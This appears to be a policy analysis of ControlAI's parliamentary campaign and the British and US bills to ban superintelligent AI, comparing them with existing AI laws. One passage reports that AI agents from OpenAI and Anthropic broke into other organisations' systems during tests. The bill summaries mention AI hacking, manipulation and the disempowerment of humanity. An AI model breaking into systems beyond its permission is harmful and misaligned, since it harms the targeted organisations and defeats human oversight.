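ControlAI began its British pilot in late 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. In under three months, more than 20 parliamentarians backed the campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported more than 100 supporters in December 2025.

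*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed account. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed in support of the campaign, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting signed afterwards. This rate may not hold for the rest of Parliament, because people who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation.

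ControlAI has since expanded abroad faster than it has gained British signatures. It had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and more than 400 across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany by August, according to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers had given their support, while the number of British supporters was still "125+", unchanged since May. By then ControlAI had turned to other countries and to drafting legislation, but it may also have run out of British lawmakers who were easy to persuade.

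Nearly all these figures come from ControlAI. The post by lgonza also relies on them, and it discloses that its authors belong to a group founded by some ControlAI staff. They compare the campaign with eight others and conclude that few have recruited parliamentarians so quickly with so few people. That seems fair, but recruitment is an early step. The Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the Commons. In Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which produced the Climate Change Act of 2008, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, though it committed them to less than ControlAI's campaign does.

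Backbenchers, whom ControlAI recruited, also have limited power over policy, since they can ask for a government bill but don't write it. The AI companies concentrated on the ministers who do. lgonza counts at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

The 125 signatures are not 125 votes for *A Narrow Path*. The statement says that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and asks Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Someone who wanted companies only to report accidents could sign it honestly. Later texts ask for more and have fewer backers:

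| Text | Backers | Bans superintelligence? | Requires a licence? | Refers to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's British statement | 125+ politicians | No | No | No |
| "Kill switch" amendment, March 2026 | 11 MPs as co-sponsors | No | No | Shutdown of data centres |
| Letter for the British bill, September 2026 | 70+ MPs and peers | Yes | No | Registers of users, no threshold |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and other sponsors | Yes | Yes | 10²⁵ operations |

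### Debates and submissions

ControlAI credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Miotti testified. In the Lords on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise the extinction threat, prevent superintelligence in Britain and push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). When the Lords returned to the subject at question time later that month, the answer was that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can build it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

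In its March 2025 comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, ControlAI asked for the full licensing system. It tailored its appeal to the Trump administration by inviting it to negotiate "the biggest deal in human history", under which other countries would accept American safety standards and pay their share of the cost.

The administration has not taken up the offer. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. ControlAI wanted to turn the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute into a powerful regulator. The American body receives about $10 million a year, which Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts at an eighth of the British institute's budget.

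### The British bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the kill switch amendment, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

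These signatures are better evidence of support for the plan, because the signatories endorsed a prohibition with criminal penalties. They did not endorse the plan's licences or compute thresholds, which ControlAI left out of the draft.

ControlAI's draft bill also defines superintelligence differently. The plan's limit on general intelligence would stop an AI that outperformed remote workers, while the draft bill covers an AI that could seriously damage national security by making the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services ineffective. An AI that excelled at office work might break the plan's limit years before any AI met the bill's definition. The draft bill partly compensates by banning largely autonomous AI research and requiring precautions against "precursor skills", such as hacking and manipulating people. For example, developers would have to filter their training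 data and avoid rewarding such behaviour during training.

The draft's treaty provisions are more demanding than most statements of support. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban, report annually to Parliament on progress, and hold a ministerial meeting on the ban in each half of the year, which other countries would not be obliged to attend.

The government declined to back the bill and was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time.

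It is hard to say how much of this ControlAI caused. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning three days before the letter. These events probably persuaded some politicians whom a briefing would not have persuaded. But ControlAI was prepared, with a bill ready and a list of people to call.

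### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. According to a Turkish news report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, ControlAI advised on it. The act is much closer to *A Narrow Path* than the British bill is.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban it permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written its rules. The Standard reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as for ControlAI's training licence. Integer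 operations count too, so a developer could not avoid the rule by changing the kind of arithmetic it uses.

After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop such a model and a further approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The second approval improves on ControlAI's own three licences, which include no such step.

Both chambers sent the bill to committee. In November the Democrats won control of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One of the bill's original sponsors, Yassamin Ansari, wants it at the top of the party's agenda. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds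 of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, which is unlikely, they would be about 31 representatives and 11 senators short.

### How far the law is from the plan

ControlAI's plan would require Ostrel, the invented company from the licensing example, to obtain a licence before training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but no law in the European Union, California, New York or Britain requires one.

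The **EU AI Act** comes closest to the plan. If Ostrel meant to sell its model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also have to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the market. However, Ostrel would not need permission to start training. The Act also does not generally require an independent audit, although its voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

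**California's SB 53** would not apply to the run, which falls below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If Ostrel tripled the run, it would have to publish its safety framework, release a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law does not require a licence or an outside audit. **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but incidents must be reported within 72 hours.

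**Britain** has no law that would require Ostrel to get a licence, file a report or undergo an audit because its model was powerful, and the AI Security Institute's tests are still voluntary.

Burnham's position has changed since he declined to support Sobel's bill. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for an international "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good.

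Burnham describes the problem much as ControlAI does but proposes milder measures. If written into law, his guardrails could produce reports and audits, but none includes a power for governments to refuse permission to train a model. ControlAI wants to forbid AIs from improving AIs, whereas Burnham wants people to stay in control while companies develop the technology. For now, he is asking companies to cooperate.

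### The case for asking for less

The obvious objection to *A Narrow Path* is that no government will adopt it. The blogger starship006 made a version of this objection to the plan's ban on AIs improving AIs. On this view, campaigners should use their limited access to ministers to push for incident reports, audits and emergency powers, which might pass. Events in Britain and the United States give this view some support. The British government rejected the ban but left room for narrower measures, and in July 2026 Republicans and Democrats in Congress jointly sponsored a bill to require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems.

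ControlAI replies that a plan should be judged first by whether it would solve the problem, which is the purpose of its 20-year standard. It argues that if superintelligence would kill everyone, a law requiring its developer to file a report beforehand achieves very little. Miotti also thinks the politics can change quickly. In September he conceded in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an international prohibition was ambitious, but pointed to the 70 parliamentarians who had supported one within days of Coxon's warning.

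The two positions can be compared by multiplying each measure's chance of adoption by how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. If, to use invented numbers, a worldwide ban had a 2% chance of adoption and would cut the risk by 15 percentage points, its expected reduction would be 0.3 points. A law on audits with a 50% chance of adoption would have a larger expected reduction if it would cut the risk by more than 0.6 points. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much audits would reduce the risk. ControlAI thinks they would reduce it very little, if at all, because the audited companies would still be building superintelligence.

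Campaigners can pursue both an audit law and licensing. An audit law would train inspectors and get companies used to disclosure, which would help a later licensing regulator that needs both. But it could also satisfy the public and remove the pressure for anything stronger. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, but it probably depends on whether the law's supporters describe it as a first step.

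Judging by its conduct, ControlAI seems to accept part of the objection. In Britain it began with a statement that almost anyone worried about AI could sign, then helped to draft a modest emergency power, and only then proposed a ban. It has also dropped parts of the plan. The British bill has no licences, and Miotti now says an international prohibition "does not mean a global regulator" but a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and prevent others from building it. The 2024 plan had an International AI Safety Commission to inspect everyone. A coalition may be easier to start, but China would be less likely to trust one led by its rivals.

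This is sensible politics, but it weakens the reply. If a plan must be judged by whether it would solve the whole problem, the version ControlAI is asking Parliament to pass must be judged the same way. Without licences or a compute threshold, a British government would depend more on recognising dangerous abilities after a model exists.

### When the companies asked to slow down

In September 2026 some of the people building AI began to call for restraint. Miotti quotes Coxon as saying, on leaving Anthropic, that the builders of superintelligence "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is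 right". The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) observes that politicians can no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry.

Amodei went further in a second part in November. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, his principles for legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. A law based on these principles could require considerably more than SB 53 does.

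Amodei, however, wants companies to approach more powerful AI slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, while ControlAI wants governments to forbid them to reach superintelligence. His approach would let development continue unless somebody found a reason to stop it, whereas *A Narrow Path* would keep the prohibition until somebody showed that lifting it was safe.

Miotti goes too far when he says that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Phase 2 of his own plan depends on scientists using extra time to learn how to control AI, and a slower industry would give them some. A better criticism is that it might not give them enough. To stretch ControlAI's 2024 estimate of three to 15 years to 20 years by pacing alone, companies would have to slow to 75% of their former speed if the original figure were 15 years, and to 15% if it were three. They would also have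 to keep to that speed for two decades, even though each company would gain by going a little faster than agreed.

An enforceable limit on the pace of AI development would need much of the same oversight and enforcement that ControlAI wants for its ban. A regulator would have to know who owned the chips, what the largest training runs were for and how capable the resulting models were, and would need the power to stop a company that went too fast. ControlAI could support such a law just to get the inspectors and registers, even if it thought the permitted pace was far too fast.
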